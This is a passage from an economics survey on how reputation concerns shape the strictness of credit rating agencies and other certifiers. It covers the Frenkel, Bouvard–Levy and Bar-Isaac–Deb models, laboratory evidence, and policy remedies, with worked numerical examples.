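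Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, offers a rival explanation, arguing that agencies did their job in the bond market and failed in structured finance mainly because the two markets differ in whether anyone can verify a rating. In the illustration, Elamin's explanation corresponds to a change in the chance of exposure, and Frenkel's to a change in the number of deals each client will bring. The two conditions reinforce each other, and both encouraged leniency in mortgage securities, so we cannot tell from the crisis alone which mattered more.

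A company that constantly sells corporate bonds would be a better test, because investors can check its ratings over time but it is also a valuable repeat client. If Frenkel is right, an agency should be somewhat lenient with it. If only verifiability mattered, the agency would stay strict. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found better average ratings among firms with longer agency relationships, although firms that last that long may be sounder.

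### Whether clients know their own quality

A private reputation forms quickly in the illustration because the client is certain that its product is bad, and it forms more slowly when the client is less sure. After a pass, a client who is 90% sure that the product is bad raises its belief that the certifier is lenient from 20% to 63%, and one who is 70% sure raises it to 43%. A client who knows no more than the public raises it only to 26%, and the certifier then has practically no private reputation.

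Bouvard and Levy think the assumption is reasonable for mortgage securities, because the sellers are sophisticated financial institutions that have better information about what they sell. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2020) add that agencies get much of their information from the issuers. But the assumption is strongest when a banker knows that particular loans in the pool are poor. It is weaker for the forecasts of house prices and joint defaults on which the top grades depended, because a banker who shared the agencies' optimism about house prices would not have seen an AAA rating as a favour.

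Clients can also learn which agency is more lenient by comparing agencies' requirements, without knowing the true quality of the securities. If one agency requires 30% of a pool to rank below the AAA slice and another requires only 20%, the banker can sell 70% of the pool as AAA with the first agency and 80% with the second.

This makes a reputation for leniency more plausible, but it also weakens the case for Frenkel's mechanism. A client who can compare preliminary ratings before hiring anyone can pick the lenient agency on a first visit, without remembering how it behaved on earlier deals. Repeat business would then matter mainly because it makes the client more valuable to the agency. Frenkel's account also requires that past favours change what clients expect.

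### Whether clients want a lenient certifier

A typical client gains from a certifier's leniency only while the public underestimates it. This qualifies the traditional argument that clients should not want leniency because they too need the public to trust the certifier. If everybody knew the certifier's type, the client would have no reason to prefer leniency. With a certifier known to be lenient, the client would sell every bond for $82. With one known to be strict, it would sell its sound bonds for about $98.70 and nearly all its weak ones for $40, which also averages $82. But if the client alone knows that the certifier is lenient and the public puts the chance at 25%, the client can sell every bond for about $93.30, some $11 more than the average bond is worth.

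So the client wants leniency that nobody else knows about, and both the client and the certifier benefit from the certifier's good name. Ratings can therefore be inflated even though clients need a credible certifier, a need that the traditional argument treats as a safeguard. However, a client whose bonds are more than about 90% sound would do better with a certifier that everyone knows to be strict.

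A certifier in a concentrated market also has too few other clients to keep its public reputation by being strict with them. The rating agencies could avoid this problem because their record on corporate bonds supported their grades on mortgage securities.

Keser and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people reward leniency when they cannot ask for it. They paired 86 participants at the University of Göttingen for 20 rounds, with one of each pair acting as issuer and the other as rating agency. In each round a product had an even chance of being good or bad. The issuer, who didn't know the quality, decided whether to request a rating. The agency then saw the quality and published a rating, and both learned the truth at the end. An issuer earned 160 points for a good rating, 20 for a bad one and 95 for not asking. The agency earned 100 for a true rating but only 10 if the issuer didn't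 ask. The penalty for a false rating was 10 points in one version and 50 in the other. It represented damage to the agency's reputation with investors, or a fine.

In a single round, the agency always does best to tell the truth. The issuer can then expect 90 points from a rating, which is less than 95, so it should not ask for one. Over many rounds, they can use a different strategy. If the issuer thinks that, with probability *μ*, the agency gives everything a good rating, a request is worth 90 + 70*μ* points. This is more than 95 once *μ* exceeds one in fourteen, so even a slight suspicion of leniency is enough to make the issuer ask.

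When the penalty was low, issuers requested ratings 79% of the time, and agencies gave bad products a false good rating in 57% of cases. When the penalty was high, these figures fell to 71% and 46%. Issuers were more likely to return to an agency that had rated their last bad product as good, and less likely to return to one that had rated a good product as bad. False ratings became much rarer in the final round, when there was no future business to win, which suggests that the agencies lied strategically and not out of kindness.

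The participants reached this arrangement without an explicit deal, since they were not allowed to talk to each other and the agency's fee did not depend on the rating. This strongly supports the issuer's side of Frenkel's mechanism. The experiment provides much less evidence about the investor's side, because no investors took part and the penalty for a false rating was certain and fixed, whereas in a real market it depends on whether anyone notices.

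### Remedies

Frenkel's paper also discusses policy. The mechanism itself provides a way to judge several remedies that regulators and economists have tried or proposed.

Charging upfront, as the three main agencies agreed to do in 2008, removes an agency's immediate reward for a good rating, but not the prospect of future business. Keser and colleagues make this criticism of the 2008 agreement, and their experiment, in which issuers paid in advance and the agency published every rating, supports it. Publishing every rating stops issuers from hiding the ones they dislike, but an agency can still be generous.

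Heavier penalties work only if they are large compared with the future business at stake, and regulators rarely know where the threshold lies. In the experiment, raising the penalty from 10 points to 50 had no statistically significant effect on the overall rate of false ratings. This is to be expected, because until the penalty reached 180, an agency that always gave good ratings would still do better than one nobody hired. In the bond illustration, where the client will bring twenty more bonds, leniency becomes unprofitable after a modest rise in the chance of exposure, from 10% to 12%, or in the cost of exposure, from $75 to $86.

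Another approach is to let the public see more of what the client sees. Ronchetti (2017), in *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure*, examines an amendment to European Union rules that requires agencies to disclose any issuer's request for a preliminary rating. Investors can then see when an issuer approached an agency but did not hire it. This brings the public closer to the case above, in which a run of passes with no refusals looks suspicious. But a list of requests does not reveal what the agency told the issuer, which is the information that builds a private reputation.

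Regulators can also require two ratings, though a second rating is little help if the same client chooses both agencies. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2018) study this rule in *Incentive and constraint regulations of rating inflation in collusion*, using a later model of dual reputation in which the two agencies may collude. They find that the rule can curb inflated ratings when they treat the phases of the economic cycle separately and investors punish inflation at a rate within a certain range. When they leave the cycle out, the rule has no effect.

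The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the client choose the certifier. A client's private belief that the certifier is lenient would then bring it no extra business, so a false pass would risk exposure and earn nothing in return. The platform-pays proposal by Mathis and colleagues takes a similar approach. Rotation would partly remove the incentive for leniency, since the certifier in the illustration has no reason to be lenient with a client who will bring it fewer than ten more bonds. Under either scheme, the certifier would still care about its reputation with whoever assigns the work, so the outcome would depend heavily on what that body wanted and how much it could see.

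## A certifier that prefers to be only moderately accurate: Bouvard and Levy's model

Frenkel's agency inflates ratings because its clients know something about it that investors don't. In Matthieu Bouvard and Raphaël Levy's model, circulated in 2013 and published in *Management Science* in 2018, sellers and buyers hold the same belief about the certifier, but it still has a reason to be inaccurate. Sellers of good products want it to be as accurate as possible. Sellers of bad products want it accurate enough for buyers to trust the certificate, but not so accurate that their products have no chance of getting one. A certifier that earns a fee from every applicant wants both groups to apply, so it may do best with a reputation for moderate accuracy.

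### Who applies, and what buyers pay

Each seller owns one product, which is good with probability *g*. Buyers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0. The owner of a bad product will accept any price. The owner of a good one has a reservation value, the lowest price they will accept, which varies among owners. Only the owner knows the product's quality and the reservation value. Bouvard and Levy assume that good products are rare enough that nothing sells without a certificate.

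The certifier passes every good product and passes a bad one with probability *q*, so a rejection proves that the product is bad. An application costs the seller *k* whatever the result. With only one certifier, we can treat all of *k* as an upfront fee.

Let *P* be the price of a certified product, *r* the highest reservation value at which the owner of a good product still applies, *S*(*r*) the share of good products with a reservation value of *r* or less, and *a* the share of bad products whose owners apply. Three conditions then describe the market:

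- Owners of good products apply if the price covers both the fee and their reservation value, so *r* = *P* − *k*.
- Owners of bad products apply until the chance of passing is just worth the fee, so *qP* = *k*.
- Buyers pay what a certified product is worth on average, so *P* = *gS*(*r*) / [*gS*(*r*) + (1 − *g*)*aq*].

The condition on bad products holds because, if applying were profitable for their owners, more of them would apply, more bad products would pass, and the price would fall until the profit disappeared. Bouvard and Levy restrict the model to cases in which some of these owners apply and others don't.

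It follows that *P* = *k*/*q* and *r* = *k*(1 − *q*)/*q*. A more accurate certifier therefore has a higher certified price and attracts more good products. Its revenue is the fee times the number of applicants, which simplifies to

*R* = *gS*(*r*)(1 − *r*).

The formula can be read as a division of what buyers pay. In total, they pay exactly what the good products they receive are worth, *gS*(*r*). Owners of bad products break even on average, and each owner of a good product who sells keeps *r* after the fee. The certifier gets the rest, 1 − *r* for each good product sold. As the certifier becomes more accurate, more good products sell, but it keeps less on each one.

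### Why revenue rises and then falls

Suppose that 40% of products are good, an application costs 0.2, and the reservation values of good products are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then *S*(*r*) is *r*, and revenue is 0.4*r*(1 − *r*). Revenue peaks at 0.100 when *r* is one half, where the price is 0.70 and a bad product has a 28.6% chance of passing.

| Chance that a bad product passes | Price of a certified product | Good products submitted, per 1,000 in the market | Bad products submitted, per 1,000 in the market | Fee revenue per product in the market |
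|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 80 | 240 | 0.064 |
| 33.3% | 0.60 | 160 | 320 | 0.096 |
| 28.6% | 0.70 | 200 | 300 | 0.100 |
| 22% | 0.91 | 284 | 129 | 0.083 |

When the pass rate for bad products falls from 50% to 33.3%, more owners of both good and bad products apply. A bad product is less likely to pass, but the higher price of certified products more than makes up for it. If the certifier lowers the rate further to 28.6%, it loses 20 bad products and gains 40 good ones. If it then lowers the rate to 22%, it gains another 84 good products but loses 171 bad ones, and its revenue drops by about a sixth.

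The stricter certifier would be better for society, because only sales of good products create value. In this example, the gains from trade rise from 0.150 to 0.183 per product when the pass rate falls from 28.6% to 22%. The certifier ignores that gain because it earns the same fee from every applicant, good or bad.

None of this matters unless the certifier can be highly accurate. In the example, a certifier that can never catch more than 71% of bad products stays on the rising part of the curve, so it always wants a better reputation, as in the traditional models. Bouvard and Levy assume in their 2013 paper that the range of possible accuracy extends beyond the peak. They are accordingly more careful in the abstract of the 2018 version than in that of the working paper, and now write that profit "can be" hump-shaped.

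### Why a certifier with a strong name tries less

Bouvard and Levy then add a second period. The certifier has either a better or a worse technology for catching bad products, but doesn't know which. Its reputation is the probability everyone assigns to its having the better one. In the first period, the certifier can secretly make its test slightly more or less accurate than its technology alone would make it, but either change is costly. Lowering accuracy may mean destroying or falsifying information, or risking a lawsuit. Bouvard and Levy compare this with the conduct of rating agencies described in a 2008 SEC report, which adjusted their models, or the information they fed into them, without directly altering the resulting ratings.

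After the first period, everyone sees both the verdict and the product's true quality, and a new seller and new buyers arrive. Suppose the worse technology catches 50% of bad products and the better one 78%, which covers the range in the table. The certifier's revenue is then highest at a reputation of about 77%.

A certifier with a reputation of 90% that receives a bad product earns more next period if it passes the product and everyone finds out than if it catches it. After the mistake, its reputation falls to 80% and its revenue is 0.100, while after a catch its reputation rises to 93% and its revenue is 0.092. A certifier with a reputation of 30% earns more after a catch, which raises its reputation to 40% and its revenue to 0.086, than after a mistake, which lowers them to 16% and 0.073.

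If the cost of a change *x* in accuracy is ½*mx*², the certifier chooses

*x* = *b*(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *m*,

where *b* is the chance that the product in front of it is bad, *R*₁ is next period's revenue after a catch, and *R*₀ is next period's revenue after a mistake. The certifier with a weak name tries harder than it would if nobody remembered its record, and the one with a strong name tries less. In the example the change comes at a reputation of about 80%. At that point the certifier makes no special effort in either direction, although its audience is still unsure about it. In models with only one audience to please, that uncertainty is what makes effort worthwhile.

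The certifier collects its fee before doing any work and earns nothing extra for passing an applicant, so its only motive is to attract more applicants next period. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, by contrast, the agency is tempted by today's fee but would always prefer a better reputation.

The certifier also gains nothing on average by trying less. Buyers expect a certifier with a strong reputation to slacken, and they allow for this when they judge its record. The MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky makes the same point in *Lecture 10* (2024) about Bengt Holmström's model of workers who try to impress employers, on which Bouvard and Levy partly base theirs. Effort pays for the worker, he writes, "but market isn't fooled" in equilibrium. The certifier's slackening costs money and makes its verdicts worse. It persists because a certifier that stopped while everyone still expected it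 to slacken would catch surprisingly many bad products and look too strict.

Taken literally, this means that a certifier with an excellent reputation would be pleased if the public learned that it had passed a bad product. Moody's did not behave that way, and Molé would hardly have defended its record on defaults if defaults had been good for business. A weaker reading is more plausible. An agency may want issuers to think that a doubtful security has a reasonable chance of a good rating, and may therefore put less work into finding its faults, without wanting the result publicised.

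### What a rival does

The effect of competition depends on whether a seller may use only one certifier or several. Bouvard and Levy suppose that a certifier is the only one in the market in the first period and faces a rival in the second. Nobody knows beforehand how good the rival's reputation will be, and every level is equally likely.

Under single-homing, a seller may use only one certifier. Owners of good products all choose the one with the better reputation for accuracy. Owners of bad products have to follow, because buyers would assume that any seller using the less reputable certifier had a bad product. The more reputable certifier therefore takes the whole market. The incumbent's expected revenue is what it would earn alone multiplied by its chance of beating the rival, which equals its reputation.

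This moves the incumbent's preferred reputation in the example from about 77% to about 92%. At a reputation of 90%, its expected revenue is now 0.086 after a catch and 0.080 after a mistake, so a certifier that used to benefit from a mistake now has a reason to be careful. In Bouvard and Levy's model, however, a rival can also weaken the effort of a certifier whose reputation is still low, because the certifier may lose the whole market next period and so has less future income to protect.

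Under multi-homing, a seller may apply to both certifiers. Bouvard and Levy find that if a second certificate is cheap enough, every seller who applies to one certifier also applies to the other. Sellers of good products are sure to pass, and buyers see a second certificate as further evidence of quality, so sellers of bad products have to apply for one too. The certifiers then have the same customers and earn the same revenue, whatever their reputations.

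A bad product now has to pass two independent tests, which drives its owner away unless each test is easier. If the certifiers are equally accurate and each charges 0.2, their revenue is highest when a bad product passes both tests 44% of the time, so each certifier passes it about 67% of the time. A single certifier preferred to pass 28.6% of bad products. Most of the increase comes from the extra test, since each certifier would want to pass about 53% of bad products even if the second application were free. The rest comes from the extra fee, which discourages applicants who are likely to fail. Each certifier also wants to be less accurate when the other is more accurate.

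A rival therefore makes matters worse if the incumbent was already slackening on its own. Buyers do not necessarily lose, because they get two verdicts. Bouvard and Levy say that the overall effect would be ambiguous if both certifiers were present from the start, and the 2018 abstract states only that the range in which reputation does harm "may expand".

Corporate bonds are much closer to multi-homing. Bouvard and Levy cite a sample of 8,767 bonds, of which 99.5% had ratings from both S&P and Moody's and 70% had one from Fitch. But the result also requires buyers to see every application, and in structured finance, issuers could hide indicative ratings they disliked. An additional agency would then help the owner of a bad product by giving it another chance to pass, and each agency would have less need to make up for its rivals' strictness.

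### Experts who give bad advice to look honest

Earlier economic work on "bad reputation" had already studied cases in which a concern for reputation makes an expert's information worse. The distortion in those models is in the opposite direction from the one in Bouvard and Levy's model.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who may be honest or biased. In one example, a biased financial adviser secretly wants to get rid of surplus stock, so she always says "buy". Suppose the investor thinks it 50% likely that the adviser is honest, and an honest adviser's information is right 75% of the time. If the adviser says "buy" and the asset does well, her reputation still falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased adviser would certainly have said the same. If the asset does badly, her reputation falls to 20%. If she says "don't buy", the investor knows that she is honest.

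So an honest adviser who wants the investor to listen to her in future has a reason to say "don't buy" when she believes the opposite. The more often honest advisers do this, the more a "buy" looks like proof of bias, and eventually biased advisers stop saying it too. Morris proves that if future advice matters enough compared with today's, the investor learns nothing from today's. He also identifies two benefits to set against this loss: biased advisers restrain themselves, and the investor may find out which kind of adviser he has.

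Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show that concern for reputation can destroy all the value of a relationship. Their example is a car mechanic. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and the customer cannot tell which. The right repair is worth, say, 1 to the customer, and the wrong one is worth −2. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic has done but not whether they were right.

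Suppose customers start out thinking it 10% likely that the mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half the cars and a dishonest one replaces it in all of them, so each new engine doubles the odds that he is dishonest. After four in a row the probability is 64%, and a customer who expected an honest mechanic to do the right repair would still hire him, but only barely. After five it is 78%, and no customer would hire him.

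An honest mechanic who has replaced four engines in a row, and whose next car really needs a new one, is better off doing a tune-up, which is the wrong repair but proves he is honest. Customers foresee this and won't hire him after four engines. They then won't hire him after three for the same reason, and so on back to the start. In Wolitzky's simplified version, customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, but they never hire one whose honesty they doubt if he values a payoff one period from now at more than three quarters of the same payoff today.

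*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) asks how general this result is. It depends on customers being free to stay away, and on anything that would make them want to hire the expert carrying some risk of looking like the act of a dishonest one. News about whether the repairs worked does not solve the problem unless it is perfectly accurate. The problem disappears if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic is the kind who always does the right repair, whatever the consequences. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided if the customers, like the mechanic, have long-run aims.

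A rating agency in the position of Morris's adviser would refuse sound bonds to show that it was not biased toward issuers. In Bouvard and Levy's model, an agency with a strong reputation approves more weak bonds so that issuers will not think it too strict. They observe that their certifier wants a reputation for being what the other models call the "bad type". The models reach opposite results because different people decide whether the expert gets work. The investor and the motorist choose the expert and also rely on the advice, so the expert tries to look independent. The certifier gets its work from the people it judges, some of whom want it to miss problems.

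Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested in the laboratory whether reputation can do harm. They varied whether participants could see the past choices of a player who stayed in the game while others came and went. Reputation seldom did harm, and its benefits were smaller than theory predicts. When concern for reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, participants usually put the other player first. This is some reason to doubt that an honest mechanic would ruin a customer's engine to protect his name. It is less reassuring about certifiers, because concern for the client could lead them to pass a weak product.

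### If the certifier can change its fee

Bouvard and Levy fix the fee to isolate the effect of reputation, and much of their result depends on this assumption. They defend it as reasonable in the short run and in a heavily regulated business, and leave the interaction between fees and reputation to later work.

In the worked example, a certifier that passes only 22% of bad products earns 0.083 if its fee is fixed at 0.2. If it can cut the fee to about 0.14, enough owners of bad products return to bring its revenue back to 0.100. It can also earn 0.100 by raising the fee to 0.5 and certifying only good products, since owners of bad products won't pay that much for a 22% chance of a price no higher than 1. Any certifier in this example that catches at least half of all bad products can earn at most 0.100, and can do so by choosing the right fee. A certifier that is free to set its fee therefore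 never loses revenue by becoming more accurate, but it gains none once it catches half of bad products.

The fee matters as well. If an application cost 0.05 instead of 0.2, revenue would keep rising until the certifier caught more than 94% of bad products. Rating fees are such a small fraction of the amount borrowed that the owner of a worthless bond would apply even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Bouvard and Levy also count the cost of designing the security and paying the intermediaries who distribute it, but this deters a weak applicant only if the applicant must pay it before learning the verdict. The model therefore seems a doubtful account of bond ratings, at least if we take the numbers seriously. It may work better for school accreditation or technical standards, which Bouvard and Levy also mention, if a failed application there wastes a lot of preparation.

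Other models allow fees to vary with the certifier's strictness. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) study unsolicited ratings, which an agency publishes without the issuer's request. By giving poor unsolicited ratings to issuers who refuse to buy one, the agency can charge other issuers more, and it also shows investors that it can resist the temptation to inflate ratings. Strictness then raises revenue through higher fees, an effect that Bouvard and Levy rule out.

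Bizzotto and Vigier (2021), in *Fees, Reputation, and Information Production in the Credit Rating Industry*, compare an upfront fee with one that the agency receives only for a favourable rating. They find that agencies would choose the second kind, and that it can give them a stronger long-run incentive to gather information, even though it seems to encourage inflated ratings. In the appendix, they add that upfront fees do better when information is cheap enough.

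The worked example suggests one reason a fee for passing might help. If a seller pays 0.2 only after passing, the owner of a bad product can try for nothing, so a strict certifier no longer deters anyone from applying. Revenue is then 0.060 when 10% of bad products pass and 0.064 when none do, so the certifier prefers to be known as accurate. The danger is that it also earns 0.2 today for each bad product it passes, an incentive that an upfront fee avoids.

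### If buyers never learn the truth

Bouvard and Levy also assume that everyone learns the product's true quality before the next period. For a bond this might take years, and even then the evidence would be imperfect.

Their result holds without this assumption, as long as buyers can see rejections. For the certifier with a reputation of 90%, a rejection still proves that it caught a bad product and raises its reputation to 93%. Buyers now learn less from a pass, because the product may have been good, so the certifier's reputation falls to 88% instead of 80%. Next period's revenue is 0.092 after the rejection and 0.097 after the pass. The certifier still gains by being lenient, but only about 60% as much as before. Slower news also reduces the effort of a certifier with a poor reputation, because it has less to gain from catching a bad product if its passes don't hurt its reputation.

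If buyers learn neither the true quality nor which applicants failed, they see only passes. A single verdict then cannot change the certifier's reputation, so the certifier has no reason to raise or lower its accuracy. Rejected applicants would still know that they had failed, and the owner of a bad product that passed would know that the certifier had made a mistake. Bouvard and Levy's model leaves out this knowledge because each seller appears only once and everyone shares the same belief.

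## Whether both audiences see the same things: Bar-Isaac and Deb's model

Frenkel's model and Bouvard and Levy's differ over whether clients know more about the certifier than the public does. In a 2014 paper, the economists Heski Bar-Isaac and Joyee Deb make this difference their main question. Their agent has two audiences that want opposite things. They compare common observation, in which both audiences see everything the agent does, with separate observation, in which each audience sees only part of it. Compared with what it would earn if it had no reputation to think about, the agent earns at least as much under common observation and the same or less under separate observation.

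The agent in the model need not be a certifier. Bar-Isaac and Deb's running example is a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director, but they also mention a credit rating agency that builds a reputation with both issuers and investors.

### Two tasks and two types

Applied to certification, the model gives the certifier two tasks in every period. It deals privately with the client, for example by giving an indicative rating or advice on how to structure a deal, and it produces published work. It can do each task leniently, moderately or strictly. The client likes leniency best, and the public likes strictness best. Under separate observation, the client sees only the private dealings and the public sees only the published work, but both audiences care about both tasks.

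The certifier is either a lenient or a strict type, and only the certifier knows which. Each type can work in its natural way at no cost. Working in the opposite way costs *C* per task, and moderate work costs either type *c*, which is at most *C*.

Each audience pays 1 for each task that it expects the certifier to do in its favourite way, *m* for each that it expects to be done in a moderate way, and nothing for each that it expects to be done in the opposite way. It pays for both tasks, including the one it may never see. Let β again be the value today of a dollar received one period from now.

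Suppose β is 0.9, *C* is 0.8, *c* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.8. The certifier might be honest and do both tasks in its natural way, so that one audience pays 2 and the other pays nothing. It might cater to both audiences by being lenient in private and strict in public, whatever its type. Or it might do moderate work on both tasks. Bar-Isaac and Deb look for equilibria in which the certifier does not randomise and its behaviour depends only on what the audiences currently believe.

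| What the certifier does | What it earns per period | If both audiences see both tasks | If each audience sees one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honesty | 2 | Always possible | Possible if *C* is at least 2β/(1 − β), here 18 |
| Catering to both | 2 − *C* = 1.2 | Impossible | Possible if *C* is at most β, here 0.9 |
| Compromise on both | 4*m* − 2*c* = 2.6 | Possible if *c* is at most β(2*m* − 1), here 0.54 | Impossible |

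With these numbers, the certifier can earn 2 or 2.6 when everyone sees everything, but only 1.2 when each audience sees one task.

### When each audience sees only its own task

A lenient certifier that is catering does strict published work, which costs it 0.8 in every period. If it stops, the public concludes that it is lenient and never pays again, while the client has seen nothing new and goes on paying 1. Leaving out today's payments, which are the same either way, catering is worth 10 to the certifier and stopping is worth 9. The certifier therefore keeps catering, and a strict certifier has the same reason to keep humouring the client.

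Catering gains the certifier nothing on average. The client knows that the published work will be strict, so it pays for only one lenient task, and the public likewise pays for only one strict task. Together they pay 2, which is what an honest certifier would earn, but the certifier bears an extra cost of 0.8.

The lenient certifier would rather be honest, but neither audience could believe it. If both audiences expected honesty, it would earn 2 from the client and nothing from the public. By publishing strict work once, at a cost of 0.8, it could convince the public that it was the strict type and earn 2 from each audience in every later period. Pretending would be worth 35.2, compared with 18 for honesty. A certifier could convince both audiences of its honesty only if pretending would cost it at least 18.

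The threshold is this high partly because Bar-Isaac and Deb assume that an audience stops learning once it is certain of the certifier's type, so a single pretence earns permanent trust. Their earlier draft, *Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (2012), reports similar results when audiences notice later inconsistencies and the agent has to keep up the pretence. In the example, the threshold would then fall from 18 to 1.8, still more than twice the actual cost.

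Compromise fails for a different reason. If the client expected moderate treatment, a lenient certifier could be fully lenient instead without losing anything, and the public would never know. So a lenient certifier never treats the client moderately, and moderate treatment would prove that the certifier was strict. A strict certifier would then have nothing left to hide, so it would treat the client strictly, as it prefers. The same argument applies to the published work. Allowing the certifier to randomise makes little difference, since moderate work can then last for only a finite number of periods, and a sufficiently patient certifier never does any.

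When working against type costs between 0.9 and 18 in the example, catering costs too much to last and honesty is still not believable. The one remaining pattern, catering to one audience while being honest with the other, requires a certifier so impatient that β is below one half. The certifier would have to randomise, and Bar-Isaac and Deb do not give a full account of that case. Their argument that separate observation does harm is therefore clearest where a certifier can behave differently towards each audience at low cost.

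### When both audiences see everything

When both audiences see the same actions, a certifier gains nothing by catering to them. A lenient certifier that acts strict in public earns 1.2. If it stopped pretending, it would earn 2 from the client and nothing from the public, and it would have no costs. Honesty is believable for the same reason, since a certifier that pretended to be the opposite type would win one audience, lose the other, and bear the cost of pretending.

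Compromise can now last, because a certifier that departs from it on either task reveals its type to both audiences. In the example, again leaving out today's payments, staying moderate is worth 22.8 to the certifier and revealing its type is worth 18. In the table's condition, 2*m* − 1 is what moderation adds to the payment for a task, since the two audiences together pay 2*m* for moderate work and 1 for work done in either extreme way. Each audience must value moderate work at more than the average of its favourite and its least favourite. If *m* were 0.6 instead of 0.8, moderation would earn the certifier 1.8 a period, less than honesty.

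A middling reputation is therefore worth more than a clear one. The certifier earns 2 if everyone is sure it is strict, 2 if everyone is sure it is lenient, and 2.6 if nobody knows. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) make the general point in *What is a good reputation?* that the return to reputation need not keep rising when audiences want different things. Bouvard and Levy find a similar peak, which comes from the mix of sellers who apply. The peak here arises because the audiences expect a certifier of unknown type to keep compromising, and they never learn its type as long as it does.

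When both audiences see everything, compromise is possible but not guaranteed. Honesty remains an equilibrium, so if the audiences expect the certifier to reveal its type, it will. Compromise also requires that the relationship have no known end. In a two-period version, compromise never happens, because in the last period the certifier would do whatever required no sacrifice, and an uncertain reputation would have no value.

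Bar-Isaac and Deb also suppose a small chance that the agent always works the same way, whatever happens. Under common observation, a patient certifier can imitate this kind of agent and earn almost as much as if it had committed to the best policy. It cannot do this under separate observation. If both audiences believed that a lenient certifier always compromised, it could treat the client leniently, keep its published work moderate, and earn 3.3 a period instead of 2.6. Audiences who foresee this will not believe that it always compromises.

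Real certifiers fall between the two cases, since investors sometimes find out how an agency treated an issuer. Bar-Isaac and Deb considered audiences that always see the task that concerns them and see the other one with some probability. They report that the results mix the two extremes, so a small chance of exposure should make catering somewhat harder to sustain without ruling it out.

### Whose welfare improves

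In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, reputation is good under common observation in the sense that it raises the agent's own payoff. That payoff is a reasonable measure of welfare in the model because each audience pays the full value of the work it expects, so the agent earns the total benefit minus the cost. A certifier's public usually pays nothing, so its losses from a lenient verdict do not reduce the certifier's payoff unless they damage the certifier's reputation.

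Even though everyone in the model sees everything, compromise can leave the public worse off than honesty, with softer verdicts than it would choose. Compromise is worth 1.6 to the public, before any payment. Honesty is worth 2 if the certifier is strict and nothing if it is lenient, so the public prefers honesty when it thinks the certifier is more than 80% likely to be strict. The certifier always prefers compromise. A client who is equally sure that the certifier is strict also prefers compromise, because honesty would then be worth less than 0.4 to the client.

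The agent in the model also has no facts to get right. A project that is half finance and half marketing may be a good project, but a rating halfway between the correct grade and a flattering one is wrong. Bar-Isaac and Deb recognise that certification differs from their setting because the decision to certify changes the price at which buyers and sellers trade. They also leave out audiences whose interests partly agree, as when clients need the public to trust the certificate.

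That omission matters when the client can see more than the public, as when an issuer reads both an agency's published ratings and its private indications. If the client in the model could see both tasks while the public saw only one, catering would stop. A lenient certifier would no longer be strict in public, because the client would pay it 2 to be lenient on both tasks, whatever the public thought. No real issuer would pay for leniency that everybody knows about, so Frenkel's model handles this case better.

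Common observation does not always keep a certifier rigorous either. Bouvard and Levy's certifier becomes less rigorous even though everyone sees how its verdicts turn out. Its fee is fixed, so it gets none of what buyers gain from greater accuracy, whereas Bar-Isaac and Deb's audiences pay in full for what they value. Common observation therefore seems to work best when the certifier's income also reflects what the verdict is worth to the public.

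### Earlier work on two audiences

Economists had studied agents with two audiences since the 1980s, mostly in cases where both see the same signal. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, consider a firm whose choice of financing is visible to both lenders and a rival. The firm wants to look strong to lenders without provoking the rival, and often firms of every kind choose the same financing. Austen-Smith and Fryer (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of "Acting White"*, find a similar pattern among students whose schooling impresses employers but can cost them acceptance by their peers. The ablest students stand out, while those of middling ability all choose the same level of education.

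In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) ask when a speaker who cannot prove anything will tell the truth. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it strong and its trade union to think it weak. Suppose being thought strong by the raters is worth 3 to a strong firm and 1 to a weak one, while being thought weak by the union is worth 1 to a strong firm and 3 to a weak one. In private, every firm tells the raters that it is strong and the union that it is weak, so neither learns anything. In public, a firm that tells the truth gains 3 with one audience and gives up 1 with the other, so both kinds of firm are honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They also describe subversion, in which a speaker who would be honest with one listener in private is not honest in front of both.

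Later work supports public speech when nobody can check the speaker's claims. In *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) find that if a speaker can inform both listeners through private messages, it can also inform them through public ones. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that when the speaker can prove its claims, mutual discipline disappears, and the speaker may reveal everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. Whether openness helps may therefore depend on whether the certifier can prove its findings to outsiders.

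### Serving one audience

An agent in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model would choose common observation, where both audiences see the same things, if it could. A certifier might try to achieve this by publishing its indicative ratings and its advice to clients, while an agency that issues some ratings privately moves away from it. If common observation is impossible, the second-best choice may be to give up on one of the audiences. The agent then collects fees from only one audience and makes sure the other knows it.

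In the example, a strict certifier that took money only from the public would earn 2 a period, because its choice would reveal its type. Catering to both audiences earns it 1.2. A new certifier that does not yet know its type does better by committing to the public if the chance that it is strict is above 1/(1 + *C*), or about 56%. At 70%, it can expect to earn 1.46 a period.

The commitment is believable because outsiders can check who pays a certifier more easily than they can check what it does in private. Bar-Isaac and Deb's argument for focus applies even to a firm that could excel at everything, since customers who cannot judge all of its work would still suspect it of favouring somebody else. Management writers often recommend focus for a different reason, which is that no firm can excel at everything.

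The model treats the audiences alike, so a lenient agent could just as well give up the public and serve clients openly. A certifier can sensibly commit only to the public, because if it were known to work only for clients, it would have little to sell them except advice. In the model the public pays 2 for strict work, but in practice people can free-ride. Unless some other payer replaces the client, the certifier gives up a real income for one it may not be able to collect.

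Giving up the client's fees would not make every certifier strict either. A lenient certifier that had committed to the public would be strict in its published work, because the public could see it. It would still be lenient in its private dealings, because strictness there would lower its payoff by 0.8 and nobody would notice.

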